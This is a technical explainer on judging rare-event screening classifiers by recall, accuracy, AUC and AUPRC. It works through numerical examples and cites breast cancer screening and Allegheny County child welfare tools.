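# Using recall, AUC and accuracy together to judge a screening classifier for rare, high-stakes events

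## What do recall, accuracy and AUC measure?

A screening classifier is a test, checklist or statistical model used to find the few people in a large group who face a serious event. The event might be an undetected breast cancer, or severe harm to a child whose family has been reported to the authorities. Researchers judge these classifiers mainly by recall (the share of events the classifier catches), accuracy (the share of all people it classifies correctly) and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well it ranks people by risk).

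Most classifiers give each person a score, often an estimated probability of the event. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags everyone whose score is at or above it. A flag is not a diagnosis. *NHS population screening explained*, a British government guide, compares screening to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who remain have a higher chance of the condition and are offered further investigation. In breast screening, that may be an ultrasound scan and then a biopsy. In child welfare, a member of staff usually reads the case and decides whether to investigate.

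### One population and one table

Take a population of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have or will have the event. The prevalence, or base rate, is 1%. Breast screening in England comes close to this: NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers found in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened. (That count leaves out the cancers that screening missed, so the true prevalence was somewhat higher.)

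Now suppose that a classifier, Model B, screens these 10,000 people at the threshold its developer shipped it with. It flags 1,050 of them.

| | Event | No event | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,050 |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed events) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures come from dividing one part of this table by another.

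| Measure | Calculation | Model B | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 60 / 100 | 60% | sensitivity, true positive rate |
| False positive rate | 990 / 9,900 | 10% | one minus specificity |
| Precision | 60 / 1,050 | 5.7% | positive predictive value (PPV) |
| Accuracy | (60 + 8,910) / 10,000 | 89.7% | |
| Flag rate | 1,050 / 10,000 | 10.5% | |

People often confuse recall and precision, which both have the 60 true positives as their numerator. Recall divides that number by the number of people with the event, while precision divides it by the number of people flagged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference in terms of time. Recall looks back from a known outcome to how the model had classified the person, while precision looks forward from the flag, as a doctor or social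 worker with a flagged case does. With Model B, that doctor or social worker should expect about one real event in every 17 or 18 flags.

Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. For example, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% when radiologists had AI support and 73.8% when they did not. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the false positive rate was 1.5% in both.

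In breast screening, to "recall" a woman means to call her back for more tests, so a "recall rate" is a flag rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 54.1% and a recall rate of 6.5% for a Google system tested on mammograms from 115,973 women in the NHS programme. Machine learning researchers would call the 54.1% recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a "PPV of recall" of 17.9% for German radiologists with AI support. This is precision, meaning that 17.9% of the women the radiologists called back had cancer.

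Recall also depends on what the researchers count as an event. The 54.1% is lower than the Swedish 80.5%, but Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months of the mammogram, including those that doctors found only at the next screening round three years later. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the same system had a recall of 91.3%.

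### Accuracy against two rules that need no model

A rule that flags no one classifies all 9,900 people without the event correctly and the 100 with it incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore 99%, more than nine points above Model B's, but its recall is zero. A rule that flags everyone has 100% recall and 1% accuracy. Neither rule uses any information about the people it classifies, so any recall or accuracy figure has to be compared with theirs.

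The reason for the 99% is visible in a formula that Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, set out:

accuracy = recall × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Model B's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.897, where recall has a weight of 0.01 and specificity has a weight of 0.99. Catching all 100 events with the same number of false alarms would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 9% without catching any more events would raise it by almost a full point.

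A classifier is more accurate than the rule that flags no one only if its precision is above 50%. That rule makes one error for each event. A classifier removes one of those errors with every true positive and adds one with every false positive, so its true positives must outnumber its false positives. Very few screening programmes for rare conditions come near that precision. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the German radiologists with AI support called back 37.4 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.7 of them. That is about 31 false alarms per 1,000 women, so calling back nobody would have been more accurate by about 2.4 percentage points. This is no reason to close the programme, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary ultrasound, and accuracy counts them equally.

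"Accuracy" is also used more loosely in medicine. Grunau and Linn note that authors often use the word for any comparison of a test with a reference standard. For instance, "diagnostic accuracy" in the title of the Google mammography study refers mainly to sensitivity and specificity.

### Moving the threshold: the ROC curve and AUC

Model B's table shows its results at one threshold. At a lower threshold, the model would flag more people, catching more events but also raising more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, recall on the vertical, and one point for every possible threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the model flags no one, and ends in the top right, where it flags everyone. Model B's shipped threshold is the point with a 10% false positive rate and 60% recall.

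A small real example makes the construction concrete. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, took the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of whom had disease and 58 of whom did not. One reader had rated each scan from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Each rating can serve as a threshold:

| Scans to flag | Diseased patients flagged (of 51) | Recall | Other patients flagged (of 58) | False positive rate |
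| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated 5 | 33 | 64.7% | 2 | 3.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 44 | 86.3% | 13 | 22.4% |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 46 | 90.2% | 19 | 32.8% |
| Rated 2 to 5 | 48 | 94.1% | 25 | 43.1% |
| All | 51 | 100% | 58 | 100% |

The AUC is 0.893, which is the area under the curve made by plotting these points and joining them to each other and to the bottom left corner with straight lines.

The area has a direct meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting as half:

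AUC = P(event scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Counting pairs in the CT data gives the same AUC. There are 51 × 58 = 2,958 ways to pair a diseased patient with one who had no disease. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310, and the lower rating in 161. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893.

Lowering the threshold past the 10,000 people one at a time, from highest score to lowest, shows why the area equals the probability. Each person with the event moves the curve up by 1/100, and each person without it moves the curve right by 1/9,900. Each step to the right adds a column whose height is the share of people with the event who scored higher than the person at that step. The columns add up to the average of that share over everyone without the event, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event scores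 higher than a randomly chosen person without it. (Tied scores produce a sloping step, which is why ties count as half.) The proof requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, which Hanley and McNeil considered its most important feature.

An AUC of 1 means every event outranks every non-event, and random scores would achieve 0.5. The example population contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs, so a model with an AUC of 0.80 and no ties would put 792,000 of them in the right order.

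Calculating Model B's AUC requires everyone's scores, which are not in its table. The table gives only one point on the ROC curve, at a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 60%. Because a ROC curve never falls as it moves right, the area under this one could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96.

### What depends on the threshold, and what on prevalence

Recall, accuracy, precision, the false positive rate and the flag rate all depend on the chosen threshold, so a figure for any of them means little without it. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks cases, which doesn't require a threshold.

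Kelly and colleagues saw this difference when they installed the Google system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, where it scored new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. The AUC on the new images was still 0.98, but after about two weeks the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were flagging 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked women well, but too many of them now scored above the old threshold. Moving the threshold lowered the flag rates to 6.7% and 10%.

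AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it also doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. The division would worsen the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the people given a 5% chance of the event have it. The paper's example, an ovarian tumour model called ADNEX, had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, although 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied.

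Prevalence affects a different set of measures. Suppose that Model B moves to other populations of 10,000 and that its ROC curve and its point on the curve stay fixed:

| Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging no one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 87% | 90% |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 89.7% | 99% |
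| 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 10.05% | 0.6% | 89.97% | 99.9% |

As the event becomes rarer, recall and the false positive rate stay the same because each is calculated within one outcome group. AUC also stays the same. Precision falls sharply, while accuracy rises towards the specificity of 90% even though the model has not improved.

This matters when researchers test a classifier on a sample they have put together themselves. Grunau and Linn rework a textbook study of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test whose recall (60%) and specificity (91%) are almost the same as Model B's. In the study, 227 of the 350 patients had coronary disease, and the test's accuracy was 71%. That figure depends on the mix of patients as well as on the test. Accuracy would be 89% at a prevalence of 5%, and 63% at a prevalence of 90%.

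The assumption of a fixed ROC curve is an idealisation, because a new population may differ in more than its prevalence. Its cases may be milder, for example, and harder to tell from non-cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses. Where the review found a link with prevalence, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. That is a very small change between populations with prevalences of 0.1% and 1%. The type of patient can make a much bigger difference. The same article describes an exercise test for coronary disease whose likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. Model B's likelihood ratio is 6.

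## Why can the three measures rank the same models differently?

Suppose two other developers offer Models A and C for the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the event. Like Model B, each sorts everyone into four risk tiers. The counts in this table are cumulative from the top tier down, so the second row covers everyone in a model's top two tiers.

| People counted | Model A | Model B | Model C |
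| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top tier | 30 events, 20 non-events | 10 events, 99 non-events | 25 events, 990 non-events |
| Top two tiers | 50 events, 990 non-events | 60 events, 990 non-events | 70 events, 3,960 non-events |
| Top three tiers | 70 events, 3,960 non-events | 90 events, 3,960 non-events | 92 events, 5,940 non-events |
| All four tiers | 100 events, 9,900 non-events | 100 events, 9,900 non-events | 100 events, 9,900 non-events |

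The developers also set different thresholds. Model A flags only its top tier, Model B its top two and Model C its top three, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged | 50 | 1,050 | 6,032 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 10% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 89.7% | 40.5% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 30% | 60% | 92% |

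Model A has the highest accuracy, Model B the highest AUC and Model C the highest recall. An agency that compared them on only one measure could choose any of the three, depending on which measure it used.

With only four tiers, each ROC curve is a set of straight lines, and the area under it is a sum of trapezoids. The width of each trapezoid is the increase in the false positive rate, and its average height is the mean of the recall at its two ends. For Model B the sum is

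0.01 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.827

A point partway along one of the lines is the average result of flagging a randomly chosen part of a tier, so the models can be compared at thresholds between the tiers.

### Accuracy is almost all specificity

Splitting the accuracy formula into its two parts shows how little recall contributes at a prevalence of 1%:

| | 0.01 × recall | 0.99 × specificity | Accuracy |
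| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.3% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Model B | 0.6% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Model C | 0.9% | 39.6% | 40.5% |

Model C catches 62 more events than Model A, which adds 0.6 percentage points to its accuracy. It also raises 5,920 more false alarms, which lower its accuracy by 59 points.

Changing the thresholds of Models B and C would not raise their accuracy above Model A's. Non-events far outnumber events in every tier of both models, so each model's accuracy is highest, at 99.0%, when it flags no one. Only Model A's top tier contains more events than non-events.

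The models' order by accuracy changes with prevalence. If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, Model A is the most accurate up to a prevalence of about 25%, Model B between 25% and 61%, and Model C above that. Grunau and Linn give the general rule that accuracy rises with prevalence when recall is higher than specificity, and falls when recall is lower. Model C has a recall of 92% and a specificity of 40%, so its accuracy rises as the event becomes more common, while the accuracy of the other two falls.

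One common fix is to use balanced accuracy, the simple average of recall and specificity. It is 65% for Model A, 75% for Model B and 66% for Model C. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) compares measures for choosing a language model to judge other models' output. Accuracy was the worst of the measures at finding the best judge when the class of interest was very rare. Using balanced accuracy instead roughly halved the average loss from choosing a worse judge, from 0.067 to 0.033. But giving recall and specificity equal weight is also a judgement about which errors matter. At a prevalence of 1%, balanced accuracy counts one missed event as heavily as 99 false alarms, which an agency may or may not want.

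### AUC includes thresholds that no one will use

AUC is the average recall when every specificity is equally likely, as Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out. Hand also gives a version for screening. If every flag rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average recall is

prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC

If an agency chose its flag rate at random, Model B's average recall would be 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.827 = 0.824, almost the same as its AUC of 0.827. AUC is close to this average whenever events are rare. But real programmes flag a small share of people. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, for example, German radiologists called back fewer than 4% of women.

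Most of Model B's lead over Model A comes from parts of the curve that such a programme would never reach. The lead is 0.0975 in total:

| False positive rate | Model B's area minus Model A's |
| --- | --- |
| 0% to 10% | −0.0075 |
| 10% to 40% | +0.0450 |
| 40% to 100% | +0.0600 |

Over 60% of the lead in AUC comes from thresholds at which the models would flag more than 4,000 of the 10,000 people. At false positive rates below 10%, Model A has the larger area under the curve.

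This is possible because the two ROC curves cross. They meet at a false positive rate of about 7%, where each model flags about 750 people and has a recall of 44%. For the same number of false alarms, Model A catches more events below that rate and Model B catches more above it. An agency with the staff to investigate 500 people would catch about 39 events with Model A and 31 with Model B, even though Model B's AUC is higher by almost 0.1.

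Crossing curves are common. Hand's explanation is that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and compare versions that perform about equally well, and it is unlikely that one of two similar curves will be higher everywhere. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, who compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found one that was at least as good as the others at every threshold in only one of the ten. (Hand also has a deeper objection to AUC, which concerns the costs of errors and applies even when curves do not cross.)

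AUC and accuracy can disagree even when events are not rare. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, show this with ten cases, five of them events. Here are two of their rankings, from the lowest score to the highest, with E for an event, N for a non-event and a bar for the threshold:

| Ranking | Pairs in the right order | AUC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
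| N N N E E \| N N E E E | 21 of 25 | 0.84 | 60% |
| E N N N N \| E E E E N | 16 of 25 | 0.64 | 80% |

The ranking with an AUC of 0.84 has four cases on the wrong side of the threshold, all close to it. The ranking with an AUC of 0.64 has only two, one at the very bottom and one at the very top. Accuracy counts every error equally, but AUC falls more when the misplaced cases are far from the threshold. The event at the bottom ranks below all five non-events and the non-event at the top ranks above all five events, so together these two cases put nine pairs in the wrong order.

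AUC and accuracy can disagree about which classifier is better even when each classifier's threshold is set where its accuracy is highest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give another pair of rankings with thresholds set this way, and the one with the higher AUC (0.88 against 0.84) has the lower accuracy (80% against 90%).

### Recall depends on where the threshold sits

Model C has the highest recall of the three, yet its ROC curve lies below Model B's at every false positive rate between 0% and 100%. Lowering Model B's threshold to match Model C's 60% false positive rate would raise its recall to 93.3%, slightly above Model C's 92%. Model C's higher recall therefore comes entirely from its developer's choice of a threshold that flags six people in ten.

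The rule for setting the threshold can also reverse a ranking, even when every model uses the same rule. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared a naive Bayes model (a simple probability model that treats its inputs as independent) with a decision tree. The naive Bayes model had the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but the tree had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better.

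They then calculated the average loss from errors across a wide range of possible costs, using three rules for the threshold:

| Rule for setting the threshold | Naive Bayes: average loss | Decision tree: average loss | Matching measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At the score that suits the costs, taking scores as true probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
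| At the flag rate that suits the costs, using only the order of the scores | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The naive Bayes model ranked cases well, but its scores were poor probability estimates. It had the lower loss only under the threshold rule that ignores the scores' values. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that we can't say which of two models is better until we specify how the threshold will be set.

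### Comparing recall at an equal flag rate

The simplest remedy is to make every model flag the same number of people and then compare recall. The table shows this comparison at the three developers' own flag rates and at two others.

| People flagged | Model A's recall | Model B's recall | Model C's recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 31% | 12% |
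| 1,050 | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| 6,032 | 80% | 93% | 92% |

Model C is never the best. The choice between Models A and B depends on whether the agency will flag more or fewer than about 750 people.

At an equal flag rate, recall and accuracy can no longer disagree. A model's errors are the events it misses plus its false alarms, so

accuracy = 1 − (events + flags − 2 × true positives) / people

When every model is tested on the same cases and flags the same number of them, the model with the most true positives has the highest recall, precision and accuracy, and the lowest false positive rate. A different model can still have the highest AUC, because AUC also depends on performance at all the other flag rates.

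Comparing recall at the same false positive rate works almost as well when events are rare, since nearly everyone flagged does not have the event. At a false positive rate of 10%, the three models flag between 1,015 and 1,050 people.

Some researchers set the flag rate equal to the prevalence. *VAE-Inf* (2026) does this with a credit card dataset in which 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, flagging the 0.17% with the most suspicious scores under each method. Precision and recall are then equal, because there are as many flags as events. This comparison is fair only at that flag rate. In the example, it would mean flagging 100 people, and Model A would look more than three times as good as Model B, which would mislead an agency that could investigate 1,000 people.

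The remedy also works only for models that predict the same event in the same population. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that combines models for several outcomes to help the Pennsylvania county decide who gets supportive housing. For each model, the document reports the AUC and the recall from flagging the 10% of people with the highest scores. The model for jail bookings had an AUC of 0.83 and a recall of 37%, while the model for psychiatric hospital stays had an AUC of 0.79 and a recall of 39%. But the two recall figures are not comparable. Because 16% of people had a jail booking and 12% had a hospital stay, flagging 10% of people can catch at most 63% of the first group and 83% of the second.

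The same document includes a like-for-like comparison, in which the county tested an updated version of a related mental health tool against the version then in use. It counted people with a score of 9 or 10 as high-risk, which was 17% of people with the new version and 16% with the old one. For psychiatric hospital stays, the new version was better on each measure the county used. Recall rose from 28% to 34%, precision from 40% to 48% and AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. The slightly higher flag rate could explain a little of the gain in recall, but flagging more people would normally lower precision.

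### How often the best model changes

Disagreements about the best model are common in biomedical data. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, ranked up to 23 models on each of 48 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. They counted how often the model with the best AUC lost first place under another measure:

| Measure used instead of AUC | 25 fairly balanced datasets | 23 imbalanced datasets |
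| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 7 (28%) | 12 (52%) |
| Brier score | 10 (40%) | 16 (70%) |
| Log loss, another score for predicted probabilities | 13 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
| Calibration error | 23 (92%) | 21 (91%) |

Disagreement was more frequent in the imbalanced datasets, except for calibration error, where the top model nearly always changed. "Imbalanced" here means only that one class was more than twice as large as the other, which is far from 99 to 1. The study did not compare recall or accuracy at a threshold, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

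The new top-ranked model may also be only slightly better than the old one. Across the full benchmark of 94 datasets, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the ten models with the best average ranks. AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve ranked different models first in half of the imbalanced datasets, but their overall rankings were similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.92.

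### Four models for child welfare in Allegheny County

Allegheny County also uses a classifier, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help staff decide which referrals (reports of suspected child abuse or neglect) to screen in. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of building the tool's second version. All four models predicted whether a child would enter out-of-home care, which the county calls placement, within two years.

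The candidate models could use 451 variables. Logistic regression, the baseline, adds up weighted variables. LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables of little use, kept 126. Random forest combined 500 decision trees, and XGBoost built 1,000 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20. A referral received the high-risk flag if its highest score was above 17 and it involved a child aged 16 or younger.

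| | Random forest | LASSO | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.640 |
| Flag rate | 25.1% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 56.6% | 53.7% | 57.4% | 39.3% |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 77.7% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

The accuracy row is a calculation from the three rows above it. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the true positives as a share of all referrals, and dividing that by recall gives the prevalence. For LASSO this is 0.238 × 0.476 / 0.537 = 21.1%. The other three models also give 21.1%, as they should, since the test referrals were the same. Accuracy then follows from

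accuracy = (1 − prevalence) + flag rate × (2 × precision − 1)

The first term, 78.9%, is the accuracy of flagging no one. All four models fall short of it because their precision is below 50%.

As in the example, each measure favours a different model. Random forest has the highest AUC, XGBoost the highest recall and LASSO the highest accuracy. But the differences among these three models are tiny. The 95% confidence intervals for their AUCs extend more than a percentage point in each direction and overlap almost completely, and Vaithianathan and colleagues treat the three AUCs as the same.

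The models differ in accuracy and recall mostly because they flag different numbers of referrals. LASSO and random forest have the same precision, so LASSO is more accurate only because it flags fewer referrals. XGBoost has higher recall than random forest, also mostly because it flags more. Per 10,000 referrals, XGBoost flags 110 more and finds about 16 more placements. About 12% of the referrals that random forest left unflagged ended in placement, so flagging another 110 of them at random would have found about 13. Flagging the 110 with the highest scores should have found more, probably enough to match XGBoost's recall.

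Logistic regression is clearly worse, coming last on all three measures. It flags almost the same share of referrals as LASSO, but per 10,000 referrals it finds about 830 placements, while LASSO finds about 1,130.

The figures have other weaknesses. AUC is calculated per child, while recall and precision are calculated per referral, which may involve several children, so the AUC row does not describe quite the same task as the others. The document's text also differs slightly from its table. For LASSO, the text gives a 25% flag rate, about 43% precision and 55% recall, which imply a prevalence of about 20% and an accuracy of about 77%, still below that of flagging no one. Finally, placement occurs in 21% of these referrals, so it is not a rare event. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would usually be much lower, and small differences in flag rate would affect accuracy more.

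The county chose LASSO, and *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) later evaluated that version. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that results for the high- and low-risk groups mattered more to the county than general measures such as AUC, although Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite the tool as a case of model selection by AUC. Random forest had the same precision as LASSO and a higher recall, so the results for those groups did not favor LASSO.

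LASSO did work more evenly across racial groups than random forest or XGBoost. With LASSO, Black children with a high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to enter care as Black children without one, and for other children the ratio was 3.2. The ratios were 2.7 and 3.3 for random forest, and 2.5 and 3.3 for XGBoost. LASSO was also easier to run. The tool draws on many linked databases that need constant checking, and errors are hard to trace in a deployed model made of hundreds of trees, whereas a LASSO model is a simple list of weights.

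## Is AUC the wrong measure for rare events?

Model B has an AUC of 0.83, but only 5.7% of the people it flags have the event. Many machine learning researchers think gaps like this show that AUC is misleading when events are rare. A false positive rate of 10% looks small on a ROC curve, but here it means 990 false alarms for 60 true positives. These researchers recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead.

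The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The usual way to calculate the area under this curve (AUPRC) is to go down the ranking from the highest score, note the precision at each person with the event, and take the average. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so the baseline in the example is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for AUC.

The best-known argument against using AUC for rare events is Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). A year later, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommended ROC curves for balanced outcomes such as voter turnout, but called them "generally inappropriate" for rare events. The criticism is still common. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, makes it in a section headed "Why AUC Misleads". The paper estimates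 that a model with an AUC of 0.70 would have a precision of about 70% at a prevalence of 50%, but only about 10% at 3%.

Many papers claim that AUPRC is the better measure for rare events without citing a source that makes the same claim. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers for *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. The most frequently cited source argues that the precision–recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve, but not that AUPRC is better for comparing models.

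### Does a high AUC overstate performance?

Both sides accept the arithmetic. The critics assume that people who read an AUC want to know how likely a flagged case is to be a real event. AUC can stay at 0.83 while precision falls from 40% to 0.6%, so the critics think it leaves out the most important fact about the model.

Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, because they take its purpose to be only to measure how well a model ranks cases. They also distinguish the rarity of an event from the harm of missing it, which critics often conflate. In their view, no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful, whether the event is rare or common.

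*Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting*, a study of low blood sugar in people with diabetes, warns that AUC alone can overstate performance when events are rare, and calls for precision–recall measures and calibration. But its results also show that AUPRC depends on how common events are. About 4% of its test cases were events. When the researchers tested the same models on equal numbers of events and non-events, AUPRC rose markedly while recall stayed stable.

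McDermott and colleagues add that a measure's absolute value matters little when choosing between models. Two models tested on the same people face the same prevalence, so rarity lowers the precision of both. It matters more that the measure rises for the right improvements.

The critics are therefore right that an AUC of 0.83 doesn't guarantee useful flags. But this doesn't show that using AUPRC to choose a model would lead to a better one.

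### Which ranking mistakes each measure rewards

McDermott and colleagues compare the two measures by writing both in terms of the false positive rate:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / flag rate)

AUC and AUPRC can both be calculated from an average over the people with the event, with the threshold set at each person's score in turn. AUC uses the average false positive rate, while AUPRC first divides each false positive rate by the flag rate, the share of all people flagged at that threshold. This division is the only difference between the two that depends on the model. The flag rate is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down.

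They then define a ranking mistake as a person without the event ranked immediately above a person with it. They prove that correcting any one such mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking.

Take five people, two of whom have the event (E) and three of whom do not (N), ranked from the highest score to the lowest:

| Ranking | AUC | Precision at each event | AUPRC |
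| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N E N E N (original) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/2 and 2/4 | 0.50 |
| E N N E N (upper mistake corrected) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/1 and 2/4 | 0.75 |
| N E E N N (lower mistake corrected) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.58 |

Each correction puts one more of the six pairs in the right order, so AUC rises by one sixth. AUPRC rises by 0.25 for the upper correction but only by 0.08 for the lower one.

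The theorem's claim about AUPRC has exceptions when the area is calculated as average precision. Moving an event up one place raises the precision at that event by its current precision divided by the number of people above it. This gain is usually larger near the top of the ranking, but it can be larger further down if precision increases there. In the ranking N N N N E E N E, moving the first event up one place raises the precision at that event from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Moving the last event up one place raises it from 3/8 to 3/7, a gain of 0.054. A model that ranks people sensibly will rarely produce this pattern.

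McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for cancer screening and other uses where missing an event does serious harm. Such programmes set low thresholds, so correcting a mistake among the highest scores doesn't change who is missed, yet AUPRC increases most from those corrections. McDermott and colleagues prefer AUPRC where false positives are expensive, as when a drug company can afford to test only its most promising molecules.

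This is a stronger argument against AUPRC than for AUC, because AUC rewards corrections far below the threshold as much as any others. AUPRC has the opposite fault and makes Model A look far better than Model B (about 0.2 versus 0.05), even though Model B catches more events whenever an agency flags more than about 750 people.

AUPRC can also favour one group of people over another. McDermott and colleagues consider a population with two groups and a model that is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower prevalence. They prove that as this prevalence approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the higher-prevalence group.

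Simulations tested this in two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Each step made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best version. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Results from four real datasets were less clear. AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly as the gap in prevalence grew, but results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

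### Rare events or too few events?

Another criticism is that AUC estimates are unreliable when events are rare. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that AUC varies more from sample to sample when one class is much larger than the other. Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) also caution in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* that AUC can mislead.

Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, describes a finding by Adhikari and colleagues that a model with a high AUC could have very low recall at the threshold where its accuracy was highest. But the choice of threshold may explain this result, since accuracy for rare events is often highest when a model flags almost no one.

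Minus then ran simulations to find out whether unreliable AUC estimates come from a low event rate or from a small number of events. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) is the published version of the study. The data covered about 3.1 million people with a mental health visit, of whom 0.92% had the event, a suicide attempt. Minus drew training samples of 5,000 to 1 million people, with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%. On each sample, Minus fitted a model and estimated its AUC by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the sample for testing. Minus treated the model's AUC on a separate set of 1 million people as the true value. The simulation had 84 versions, covering three types of model, and Minus repeated each one 500 or 1,000 times.

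The key comparison is between samples with the same number of events but different event rates. For example, 50,000 people at a rate of 0.92% and 100,000 people at 0.46% both include about 460 events. If the low event rate were the problem, the second sample should give worse estimates. Minus found no systematic difference between such samples in how often the confidence intervals contained the correct AUC.

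Confidence intervals were much narrower with more events. In samples of 100,000 people, the 95% intervals were about 0.04 wide with 460 events and 0.02 wide with 1,837. With only 23 events, one type of interval for logistic regression was almost 0.4 wide. In the published study, bias was close to zero with 1,000 events.

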